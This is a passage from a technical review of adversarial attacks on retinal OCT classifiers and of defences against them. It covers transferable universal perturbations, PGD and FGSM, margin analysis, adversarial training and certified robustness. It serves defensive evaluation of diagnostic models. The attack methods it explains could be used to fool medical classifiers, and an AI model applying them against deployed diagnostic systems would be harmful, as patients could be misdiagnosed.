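Shared weights matter most for foundation models, because many clinics may build classifiers on the same one. RETFound is one such model, and its OCT network was trained on 736,442 images, according to *FunduSegmenter* (2025). Searches up to December 2026 found no published adversarial test of RETFound, MIRAGE or any other retinal foundation model. The nearest result for RETFound is in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026), which reports that the model's predictions are sensitive to broad, non-adversarial changes in the background of fundus photographs.

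The closest adversarial test comes from pathology. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked seven models that turn an image of tissue into a list of features, from which a small added layer predicts one of nine tissue types. They computed a single pattern that, when added to an image, changes its features as much as possible. Computing the pattern requires neither labels nor access to the added layer. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 20 grey levels (0.078 of the full range), and computing it took 900 images and about 13 minutes on one graphics card.

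A pattern made using the model UNI2-h cut that model's accuracy to 12.3%, close to guessing. It also cut Virchow2's accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% and Prov-GigaPath's from 96.4% to 48.7%, although the attack had used neither model. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

A classifier built on a frozen MIRAGE network also has public weights and one private layer, so it is probably open to the same attack. Training the whole network further might weaken the attack, but would not necessarily stop it. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies models for electrical recordings of the brain, concludes that keeping the retrained weights private does not necessarily prevent attacks developed on the public model. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defence against the same threat for image classifiers. How well such attacks transfer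 to retrained OCT classifiers is unknown, but anyone with RETFound or MIRAGE and a set of public scans could measure it.

### Adding these attacks to a test

An attacker may need only a model's scores, its public starting weights or a similar network, so keeping the model secret can make an attack harder but does not prevent one. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of systems at risk to withhold details of the design and training data, and to consider less standard components, but only in addition to real defences. Testers should therefore report white-box results even when a classifier's weights will stay private.

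A transfer test is worth running even when the tester has the target's weights, because it can expose gradient masking. The tester trains an undefended substitute on the same scans, starting from the same pretrained weights if possible, then runs PGD on it at the main budget and tests the target on the resulting images. If PGD on the target leaves 80% of scans correctly labelled but the transferred images leave only 55%, the direct attack missed adversarial images within the same budget, and robust accuracy is at most 55%.

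When an attack made on another network does more harm than a direct attack, masked gradients are a likely cause, but the direct attack may also have stopped too early. In the fundus experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, five of the seven networks did worse with another network's pattern than with their own. Their search stopped once a pattern had changed 90% of the labels, so it would not necessarily have found the most harmful one. Longer PGD runs and an attack on the raw scores can help tell the two causes apart.

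A failed transfer attack is not evidence that a classifier is robust. Inception V3's universal pattern had little effect on some OCT networks, but those networks lost most of their accuracy to patterns of the same size computed for them. Testing with several substitute models, including one with the target's architecture, makes it less likely that a vulnerable classifier will appear robust.

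## Why equal clean accuracy can hide unequal robustness

Clean accuracy depends only on how a classifier labels the original scans, while robust accuracy depends on every image within the budget around each scan. With a budget of two grey levels (0.0078), each pixel can take up to five values, so a scan of 224 by 224 pixels has up to 5^50,176 allowed versions, a number with more than 35,000 digits. A classifier can label the original scan correctly but mislabel many of these versions, and a test on clean scans will not reveal those errors.

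### The distance to the nearest change of label

The margin of a scan is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. Under the L-infinity norm, it is

m(x) = the smallest value of maxᵢ |δᵢ| for which x + δ and x get different labels.

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions by label, and a scan's margin is its distance to the nearest boundary between regions. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each scan lies on. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the fraction of scans that lie on the correct side and have a margin larger than ε. A plot of robust accuracy against ε therefore shows how the margins vary across the test set.

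Suppose two classifiers each label 920 of 1,000 scans correctly, so both have a clean accuracy of 92%. On those scans, the first has margins of about half a grey level (0.002), and the second has margins of about six (0.024). At a budget of two grey levels (0.0078), the first has a robust accuracy of 0% and the second has 92%.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example of two classifiers that are both perfect on clean images but differ in robustness. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount *a* in the first class and darker by *a* in the second. A classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, because the lines contribute equally and only the background differs. But if *a* is one grey level (0.0039), an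 attacker can cancel the difference by moving every pixel one level. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can instead recognise the direction of the line. It also gets every image right, but an attacker has to alter the line visibly to fool it.

Fawzi and colleagues also prove a limit for linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixels. The more alike the average images of two classes are, the smaller the average margin of any accurate linear classifier must be, however it is trained. Drusen and normal scans probably have similar average images, since drusen are small bumps whose positions vary. Deep networks are not linear, so they can exceed this limit, but nothing in ordinary training makes them do so.

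Real networks with the same clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers designed to resist attacks. Two of them each labelled 75.3% of 1,000 everyday photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 (0.0157, or 4 grey levels), their accuracy fell to 38.8% and 47.0%. A third network, with a clean accuracy of 75.0%, fell to 53.6%.

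### How small changes add up

A linear classifier, such as the four-pixel example used to explain FGSM, shows where small margins come from. Its score is

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and it reports disease if the score is above zero. The largest possible fall within the budget, which FGSM achieves by moving each pixel against the sign of its weight, is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε Σ|wᵢ|,

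as long as no pixel reaches black or white. The label changes once this fall exceeds the score, so a scan with a positive score has a margin of s(x) / Σ|wᵢ|.

Clean accuracy depends only on the sign of the score, while the margin also depends on the score's size and the weights. Suppose two classifiers both give a diseased scan a score of 0.5. The first gives all 50,176 pixels a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, so Σ|wᵢ| is about 50 and the margin is 0.01 (2.5 grey levels). The second gives weights of that size to only 5,000 pixels and zero to the rest, so Σ|wᵢ| is 5 and the margin is 0.1 (25.5 grey levels).

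Now compare an attack on the first classifier with random noise of the same size. With an epsilon of 0.005 (1.3 grey levels), the attack shifts the score by

50,176 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.25.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.005, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift, measured as a standard deviation, is

ε √(Σwᵢ²) = 0.005 × 0.001 × √50,176 = 0.0011.

The attack is 224 times as effective as noise, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels. For noise to shift the score by 0.25 in a typical case, each pixel would have to change by 1.12, more than the full range from black to white.

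When the weights differ in size, the ratio is Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²). It is 1 for a classifier that uses a single pixel and reaches the square root of the number of pixels only when all the weights are the same size. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that noise must be this many times larger than the margin, up to a constant factor, to change the label with a given small probability. For weights drawn at random, the ratio is about 0.8 times the square root of the number of pixels, or 179 for a scan of 224 by 224.

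Their result also covers networks whose boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and their experiments on networks for photographs agreed with it. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already found the square-root relation for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. It also showed that an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions of change, on an image with n pixels, needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times the smallest one that works. On a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker with 500 random directions would need about ten times the smallest perturbation, which is still far less than random noise would need.

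Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear argument to explain adversarial samples, which earlier researchers had attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They also tested whether training on noisy images would help. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered by FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 (64 grey levels). A network trained on digits with each pixel's value randomly raised or lowered still misclassified 86.2%. Training on FGSM samples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, although Mądry and colleagues later found that such training may not protect against PGD. The ordinary network and the one trained on FGSM samples both misclassified fewer than 1% of clean digits. During training, the second network's error on clean validation images barely changed while its error on adversarial ones continued to change.

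Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure the share of random changes to an image that leave the network's label correct. This measure falls between clean accuracy, which tests only the original image, and worst-case robustness, which covers every allowed change. They consider it more relevant to practice than the worst case. It is a sensible measure of ordinary degradation, but it can also disagree with clean accuracy. On microscope images of bowel tissue, ResNet-50 had a higher clean accuracy than ResNet-18, but the two scored almost the same under motion blur (40.74% and 40.20%).

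But probabilistic robustness can be badly misleading as a measure of security. Suppose the first linear classifier above gives a scan a score of 0.1. Random changes of 0.005 per pixel would change the label only if they shifted the score by 89 times the typical amount. The scan's probabilistic robustness is therefore practically 100%, even though an attacker who can change each pixel by the same amount changes the label every time.

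Image size also affects robustness. If the average weight stayed the same, the effect of an attack would grow in proportion to the number of pixels, but networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard designs at the start of training, the sum of the absolute gradients grows with the square root of the number of pixels. By this estimate, the same epsilon has seven times as much effect at 224 by 224 pixels as at 32 by 32. Training changes the weights, so this factor is only a rough guide, but it is a reason not to apply a robustness figure from small OCTMNIST images to full-sized scans.

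### Robust and nonrobust features

The linear argument explains how many small effects add up in an attack, but not why training would give weight to patterns that are so easy to reverse. One answer is that these patterns help classify clean images.

Here, a feature is any pattern in the image whose strength is statistically related to the label. For a given budget, a feature is robust if it still indicates the correct label after the worst perturbation within that budget, and nonrobust if such a perturbation can make it indicate a different label. In the line example, the line's direction is robust and the slight difference in brightness is nonrobust. Training rewards both equally because both reduce the loss on clean images.

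To isolate the nonrobust features, Mouton and colleagues trained a second network on perturbed images with false labels. They made the perturbations with 100 steps of PGD, which changed the nonrobust features to match the false label. The robust features still matched the original label, which had no relation to the false one, so the second network could not learn anything useful from them. Every network started from random weights, because pretrained weights would have brought in features from other images. On images of bowel tissue with nine labels, the second network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on clean test images, compared with 11% for guessing.

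They also did the reverse and discouraged a network from using nonrobust features. For this they used adversarial training with TRADES, an objective that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack. These are the OCTMNIST results, with AutoAttack at 4/255 and the artificial corruptions of MedMNIST-C:

| Training | Clean scans | AutoAttack | Corrupted scans |
|---|---|---|---|
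| Ordinary | 82.90% | 0% | 27.72% |
| Adversarial | 72.60% | 59.00% | 60.90% |

The four labels are equally common in the test set, so balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. The ordinary network labelled 829 of the 1,000 scans correctly, and every one of them had a margin of 4 grey levels or less. The adversarially trained network labelled 726 correctly, and AutoAttack could not change the label of 590 of these. Someone choosing by clean accuracy would pick the ordinary network, which is about ten points better on clean scans but 59 points worse under attack and 33 points worse on corrupted scans.

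The results on the other four datasets were similar. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points but kept balanced accuracy at 57% to 74% under AutoAttack, while the ordinary networks fell almost to zero. The one exception was the chest X-ray pneumonia dataset, where the adversarially trained network was not the best on corrupted images. Training with a budget of 8/255 (0.031, or 8 grey levels) reduced clean accuracy slightly further.

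Mouton and colleagues would keep the nonrobust features if new scans will closely resemble the training scans and only accuracy matters, but would avoid them if the scans may change or doctors need to understand the predictions. This advice is reasonable when nobody has a motive to attack. If someone does, resemblance to the training scans offers no protection, because an adversarial sample can look exactly like one of them.

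The OCTMNIST images in this experiment were 32 by 32 pixels. By the square-root estimate, a perturbation of 4 grey levels at that size corresponds to roughly 0.6 of a level at 224 by 224. The 59% result is therefore good evidence that two training methods can produce very different margins, but not that a classifier for full-sized images would withstand a perturbation of 4 grey levels.

### Flaws in a single network

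Nonrobust features do not account for every adversarial sample. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) also describe adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. To tell the two apart, they made adversarial samples for one network and tested them on four others of the same design, trained from different random seeds. If the four networks' average scores hardly changed, the sample was a bug. If the scores changed about as much as they would between two clean images with different labels, the perturbation had altered features that all the networks used.

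On small colour photographs, a sizable share of the successful adversarial samples were bugs when the perturbation budget was small, while most used nonrobust features at larger budgets. The two types reacted differently to slight rotations, crops, flips and colour changes. At a budget of 16/255 (16 grey levels), ordinary PGD samples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, whereas samples designed not to fool other networks returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

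Bugs contribute nothing to clean accuracy, so it should be possible to remove them without reducing it. Adversarial training gave some protection against both types, and filtering the training images gave much less. Crawford and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that rebuilt the training images to contain mainly robust features, then trained an ordinary network on them. With perturbations of up to 8/255 (8 grey levels), the network's robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found that the rebuilt images still contained nonrobust features.

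Nobody appears to have made this comparison on OCT scans, where perturbation budgets of one or two grey levels are common, so bugs might be frequent. A tester can train a few copies of a classifier with different seeds and check how many adversarial samples fool all of them.

Nonrobust features can cause errors even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered photographs that robust networks classify better than ordinary ones, because nonrobust features mislead the ordinary networks. An overall lead in clean accuracy can hide such cases, so two OCT classifiers are worth comparing scan by scan.

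A network can also become more robust without losing ten points of clean accuracy. On large collections of chest X-rays, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) found no significant difference in AUC between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, as long as the adversarially trained network normalized clean and adversarial images separately. In such a case, the clean result does not show which network is more robust.

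### Does a smaller network have larger margins?

The most direct OCT evidence that networks with equal clean accuracy can differ in robustness comes from *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, by David Rodriguez and colleagues (2022). They compared four ResNets, with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and CBR-LargeT, a plain five-layer convolutional network. The researchers shuffled and split 224-by-224-pixel scans from Kermany's set ten times, trained each network from random weights on every split, and attacked about 150 test scans per label. They do not say that they split the data by patient, so the clean accuracies may be too high.

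The researchers attacked the networks with FGSM and 20-step PGD, both aimed at the label with the lowest predicted probability. The perturbation budget was 2 grey levels (0.0078) for the ordinary networks. The researchers then adversarially trained the four ResNets and tested them with PGD at 4 grey levels (0.0157).

| Network | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, FGSM | Ordinary, PGD | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, PGD |
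|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.30% | 88.58% | 78.35% | – | – |
| ResNet-8 | 95.53% | 63.85% | 55.85% | 78.12% | 47.28% |
| ResNet-20 | 95.03% | 63.00% | 35.23% | 71.01% | 62.56% |
| ResNet-32 | 95.07% | 67.88% | 37.98% | 62.77% | 57.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.20% | 68.65% | 36.13% | 88.67% | 67.95% |

After ordinary training, the clean accuracies were within 1.3 points of each other, while the accuracies under PGD were up to 43 points apart. The contrast was even greater on chest X-rays. CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50 had clean accuracies of 96.43% and 96.90%, but PGD with a budget of one grey level (0.0039) reduced CBR-LargeT's accuracy to 88.37% and ResNet-50's to 0.83%.

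Based on these results, Rodriguez and colleagues advise medical developers who cannot build a defence to choose the smallest network that performs adequately on clean images. They offer two explanations for the difference. First, saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the output, were concentrated on the diseased areas for CBR-LargeT but scattered for ResNet-50. Second, when they projected the networks' internal features onto a plane, scans lay closer to the boundary between labels for ResNet-50 than for CBR-LargeT.

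The second explanation is about margins, which the plot does not measure. The plot uses t-SNE, a projection method that keeps similar points together but can distort the distances between groups. The researchers acknowledge that reducing the features to two dimensions loses information. Recording the smallest successful perturbation for each scan would have tested the explanation directly.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the table. The four ordinary ResNets have the same clean accuracies, to two decimal places, as in the paper's results for skin photographs. The standard deviations differ, so this looks like a copying error in one set of results. The gap between the most and least robust networks was also largest at the budget of 2 grey levels. Finally, forcing a network to output the least likely label is harder than causing any error, so an untargeted PGD attack would probably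 have left fewer scans correctly labelled.

Even taken at face value, the results do not show that robustness falls steadily with size. Under PGD, ResNet-8 did about 20 points better than ResNet-20, but the three deepest networks were nearly tied. Under FGSM, ResNet-50 was the best of the four ResNets. CBR-LargeT, the most robust network, has the fewest layers, but its wide filters give it about 8.5 million weights, calculated from the description of its layers. The standard ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 each have fewer than half a million. If the paper's versions are similar, CBR-LargeT was one of the larger networks by number of weights, and its advantage may come from its design.

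Small networks can fail under attack. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested four networks, each with fewer than a million weights. On photographs of blood cells, where the networks had learned more than on OCT scans, the highest macro-F1 was 0.634 on clean images and 0.150 under PGD. TransMIL had the best clean score but came third under PGD, and the network that did best under PGD had come third on clean images.

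Adversarial training reversed the ranking on OCT scans. ResNet-50, which had been no better than the other deep networks, now had the highest accuracy both on clean scans and under attack, while ResNet-8 went from the most robust ResNet to the least. One possible reason is that a small network lacks the capacity to fit a boundary complicated enough to stay away from every training scan. Larger networks were also more robust in the RobustBench results for three XCiT networks, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 43.1% with 26 million weights to 47.0% with 46 million and 49.6% with 104 million.

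However, ResNet-8 was the most robust of the adversarially trained networks on both chest X-rays and skin photographs, so depth does not always help. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest instead that the adversarially trained network with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust. This was true on OCT scans and X-rays but not on skin photographs. Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to how the remaining networks rank, since the one with the second-highest clean accuracy was the least robust on both OCT scans and X-rays.

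Choosing the smallest adequate network is therefore a weak substitute for a defence. The advice applies only to ordinary training, and even then CBR-LargeT mislabelled more than a fifth of the scans at 2 grey levels. A developer who can train adversarially has reason to consider a large network too, though the experiment did not include an adversarially trained CBR-LargeT. With either kind of training, the developer can measure robustness instead of guessing it from the network's size. Running 20-step PGD at eight budgets on 300 scans takes 48,000 gradient steps per network. This requires about as much computation as 144,000 forward passes, or less than three minutes on a graphics card that labels 1,000 scans a second.

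## Training the classifier to withstand small changes

Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean scans only, so it doesn't teach the network to keep the same label when the pixels change slightly. Adversarial training replaces each clean scan with the most harmful version an attacker could submit and teaches the network to label that version correctly. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) calls this the most effective defence against adversarial samples. However, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, takes many times as much computation and gives no guarantee against untested attacks. Certified methods give a guarantee, but on full-sized scans it covers only changes smaller than those in most OCT tests.

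### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, E is the average over the training scans x with their correct labels y, and L is usually the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation δ within the budget, and the trainer looks for weights that minimize the average of this loss. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so the program approximates it, usually with PGD.

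In one training step on a batch of 32 scans, the program holds the weights fixed, adds a random perturbation to each scan and runs, say, seven steps of PGD. It then computes the network's loss on the resulting adversarial samples, using the labels of the clean scans, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It discards these samples and generates new ones for the next batch, because a perturbation computed for the old weights may be harmless to the updated network.

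During the weight update, the program treats the altered pixels as constants. This is valid if PGD has found the worst perturbation, because a small change in the weights then changes the worst-case loss at the same rate as the loss on the perturbed image. If the attack finds a weaker perturbation, training lowers the loss on images that aren't the worst case. This is one reason networks trained only on FGSM samples can fail under PGD.

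For a linear classifier, FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. It lowers a diseased scan's score by ε Σ|wᵢ|, so each weight adds ε times its size to the drop. Training can reduce the drop only by shrinking weights. A nonzero weight on a pixel therefore helps only if disease shifts that pixel's value by more than ε, the most the attacker can shift it.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The same reasoning explains why making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average one grey level above a neutral value in diseased scans and one level below it in healthy ones, and that each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 levels. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the two apart, but the sum of all 10,000 is on average five standard deviations from the threshold, so a classifier that adds them up makes almost no errors on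 clean scans.

Suppose the scan also contains one strong sign, such as the darkness of a fluid pocket, and that this sign differs from neutral by 40 levels with the same variation. A classifier that uses only this sign is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker with a budget of two grey levels (0.0078) can reverse all the faint pixels, so the first classifier mislabels practically every scan. The same attack only shrinks the strong sign from 40 levels to 38, so the second classifier is still right 97.1% of the time. Adversarial training at this budget pushes the network towards using only the strong sign, which lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

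The loss of accuracy has varied widely in OCT experiments. Mouton and colleagues lost ten points on small OCTMNIST images. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* reports a loss of 6.5 points for a ResNet with 50 layers and 32 points for one with 32 layers. An average can also hide larger losses for some conditions. If early drusen depend on fainter signs than large pockets of fluid, sensitivity for drusen may fall first, so it needs checking separately.

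*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* lists several attempts to reduce this drawback. GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to training images close to the boundary between labels, where an attack is most likely to succeed. LBGAT and HAT guide the adversarially trained network with an ordinarily trained network's output on the clean image.

### TRADES and its weight beta

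Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019 to make the balance between accuracy and stability adjustable. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ)) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean scan. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of scores is from another. For scores pᵢ on the clean scan and qᵢ on the attacked scan, it is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the labels, which is zero if the two sets are the same.

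Suppose a network gives a clean CNV scan scores of 0.95 for CNV, 0.03 for DME and 0.01 each for drusen and normal. Under attack, the scores become 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.35. The label is still correct, but the divergence between the two sets of scores is about 0.45. The total loss is the clean loss of 0.05 plus beta times the divergence, which comes to 0.50 with a beta of 1 and 2.76 with a beta of 6, a common setting. With a beta of 6, training adjusts the weights almost entirely to reduce the divergence.

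A beta of zero gives ordinary training. A very large beta favours a network that gives every scan the same scores, which is perfectly stable but useless. The second term also doesn't depend on the correct label, so if the network mislabels a clean scan, this term trains it to keep the wrong label under attack. Only the first term trains it towards the correct one. Because the second term needs no labels, it can be used with unlabelled scans, as in semi-supervised adversarial training.

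A simpler alternative adds the loss on the adversarial sample, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss on the clean scan. Both losses use the correct label. In the example, the attacked loss is −ln 0.55, or 0.60, and with a λ of 1 the total is 0.65. With either method, a developer can train a few networks with different weights and choose between them by clean and robust accuracy on validation patients, leaving the test set untouched.

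### Budget, attack steps and the mix of images

The training budget should be based on the threat model. A budget that is too small leaves the network vulnerable, while one that is too large makes it ignore useful signs. The budget must also be small enough that the clean scan's label remains true after the attack. If a faint druse differs from its surroundings by 6 grey levels (0.024), an attacker with a budget of 8 levels (0.031) can erase it. The network is then trained to report a druse that the scan no longer shows.

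More attack steps make better training samples but take longer. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so seven PGD steps and the weight update take about eight times as much as ordinary training. Using FGSM samples takes only twice as much as ordinary training, but carries the risk already described.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared several training mixes on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. They trained with seven PGD steps and tested with 20. On X-rays, none of the methods that used adversarial samples reduced clean accuracy. On ultrasound, training on adversarial samples alone reduced it. On mammograms, training on adversarial samples alone improved accuracy under attack by no more than five points at most budgets. They give training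 budgets of 2, 0.15 and 0.3 for the three datasets but don't specify the norm or the pixel scale, so readers can't reliably convert the budgets into grey levels.

Adversarial training alone also left their X-ray classifier sensitive to a change in contrast. Their method adds a penalty to the loss on adversarial samples if the scores differ between the clean image, a randomly altered copy and the adversarial sample. On X-rays it handled higher contrast well, and at large budgets its accuracy under attack was only three to five points below that of plain adversarial training. On ultrasound it lost some accuracy on clean images. Mouton and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training alone helped with corrupted OCTMNIST scans, so developers should measure whether it helps with their own scans.

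### GreenShield

The most detailed recent test of adversarial training on OCT scans is GreenShield, which Qasaimeh and colleagues published in May 2026. They started with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks and 86 million weights, pretrained on everyday photographs. They wanted to make it smaller and more robust.

After training the network on clean OCT-C8 scans, they ran 30 batches of validation scans through it and computed the gradient of the loss for every weight. They ranked the blocks by the average size of their gradients, removed the lowest-ranked and trained the rest for two more passes through the data. Removing six blocks cut the number of weights and the computation per scan by about half.

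| Version | Training | Clean accuracy on OCT-C8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks | 10 passes on clean scans | 96.2% |
| 6 blocks | Two further passes on clean scans | 95.6% |
| 4 blocks, rejected | Two further passes on clean scans | 89.9% |
| Final model, 6 blocks | Six passes of adversarial training, then two on clean scans | 92.5% |

The choice of six blocks was based only on clean accuracy and efficiency. A removed block could have mattered more under attack than on clean scans. Adversarially training the 12-block network as well would have shown whether it did.

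Each batch for adversarial training contained 32 clean scans, 32 PGD samples and 32 samples from the basic iterative method, all with correct labels. The budget was 8/255 (8 grey levels) and each step was 2/255, with seven steps for PGD and ten for the basic iterative method. The program made new samples for every batch and applied the budget before normalization, which avoids the scaling error. Each clean scan requires 17 gradient calculations for the attacks and three for the weight update, so six passes take about as much computation as 120 passes of ordinary training.

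Two thirds of each batch came from nearly the same attack, because PGD is the basic iterative method with a random start.

Qasaimeh and colleagues also tried to stop the network from becoming overconfident. They divided the raw scores by 1.5 and used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct label slightly below 1. This can help adversarial training by keeping the gradient from vanishing.

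They report that adversarial training lowered the success rate of every attack, and that the model was more robust than three other small transformers trained the same way, MobileViT, ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small. Their article tabulates accuracy under each attack and at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels (0.0078 to 0.063). These figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, and there are reasons to think they are loose.

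The test attacks closely resembled the training attacks. Qasaimeh and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, citing limited hardware. Neethunath and colleagues found that lightweight networks classifying skin photographs kept only 0% to 7% accuracy under AutoAttack. GreenShield's result could differ, but this finding shows why small networks should be tested with AutoAttack. The PGD attack also used only seven steps. Increasing the number of steps from seven to twenty lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about four percentage points. If the step size stayed at two grey levels in the test with a budget of 16, seven steps could move a pixel by at most 14 levels, so an attack that started from the clean scan could not use the full budget.

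A separate doubt is that their data split may have inflated the scores. They divided OCT-C8 at random by image, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and repeated this with five seeds. They present the small variation between runs as evidence against overfitting. But each random split can put scans of one patient in both the training and test sets, so the scores from all five runs can be similar and still be too high.

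The external tests are only partly independent of GreenShield's training data. The model reached 89.20% on UCSD-3, which comes from Kermany's collection. That collection shares many files with OCT-C8, so some patients, or even scans, may be in both the training data and this supposedly unseen test set. The model scored 94.78% on 115 OCTID scans, with a margin of error of about four points either way, but it had already trained on other scans from OCTID.

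That last round of training used 5,000 clean images from OCT-C8 and OCTID and no adversarial samples. It changed only the final block, the last normalization layer and the layer that produces the scores. Freezing the rest protects some of what the network learned from adversarial training, but the retrained layers could start relying on fragile patterns again. The validation check during adversarial training also used clean scans, so it could not detect a loss of robustness. Running the same attack on the same scans just before and after the final round would measure its effect. Qasaimeh and colleagues have released their code, so others can run this comparison, test with AutoAttack and split the data so that each known patient's scans stay together.

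### What the 2025 survey proposes

Liew and Agaian write in their abstract that they propose a practical defence that "outperforms current solutions", but the body of their survey contains no experiment to support this. They recommend adversarial training, preprocessing that detects or removes perturbations, and denoising autoencoders (networks trained to turn an altered image back into a clean one) as directions for future research. They also say that tests of OCT classifiers under attack remain limited.

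Some older OCT classifiers use local binary patterns, which compare each pixel with its eight neighbours and record a 1 for every neighbour at least as bright and a 0 for every darker one. The evidence that these classifiers are robust comes from tests with random noise. Two of them, with accuracies above 98.5%, remained accurate under Gaussian noise and under scattered black and white pixels.

This does not make them safe from an attacker. If a pixel and its neighbour are both at level 20, lowering the neighbour by one level (0.0039) turns a 1 into a 0. A perturbation of one level could change many codes in the smooth, dark parts of a scan. The comparisons also mask the gradient, so a fair test would use an attack that relies only on the scores.

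Dong and colleagues warn that preprocessing such as denoising can remove signs of disease along with the perturbation, because the regions that matter in a medical image often cover only a few pixels. An attacker who knows the denoiser can also compute gradients through it and the classifier together.

Other OCT work offers little evidence of a better defence. *RetiWave-Mamba* adds speckle to OCT-C8 scans in three stages during training. Its accuracy was fairly stable under the same kind of speckle, though another model did better at the strongest level. The test included no adversarial attack. Qasaimeh and colleagues describe a 2022 study of retinal images by Bharath Kumar and colleagues, in which defensive distillation did better than adversarial training against FGSM and one other attack. Because distillation can mask gradients, that ranking may not hold under an attack on the raw scores.

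### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius can change the label the classifier gives a scan. Certified accuracy is the share of test scans that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at that radius. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit. If a classifier has 60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 20% certified accuracy at the same budget, its true robust accuracy is between 20% and 60%.

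Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, can certify almost any classifier. The program makes many copies of a scan, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each and returns the most common label. Let p be a lower limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

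R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes 2.33. The proof works because a short perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot change completely.

With a σ of 0.25 (64 grey levels) and 100,000 copies that all get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.95. For a grey scan of 224 by 224 pixels, this guarantees the label only against changes of up to about 1.1 grey levels (0.0043) in every pixel. Guaranteeing it against changes of two levels (0.0078) with the same number of copies would require a σ of at least 0.46, or 118 grey levels, which would hide most of the retina's fine structure. The calculation also takes 100,000 forward passes, or 100 seconds per scan on a card that labels 1,000 scans a second.

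The classifier has to work well on noisy images, which usually means training it on them. In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues learn prompts that adapt medical image-text models to noisy images. A later version, described in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, can also adjust small added layers, and it improved certified accuracy on several kinds of medical image.

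### Certificates from Lipschitz bounds

A second method limits how much a change to the image can alter the network's raw scores. A network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if two images an L2 distance d apart always produce raw scores at most Kd apart. If the highest raw score exceeds the second by M, no perturbation shorter than M/(√2 K) can change the label. The √2 accounts for attacks that lower one score while raising the other. With an M of 0.4 and a K of 1, this certified radius is about 0.28, and computing it takes a single forward pass.

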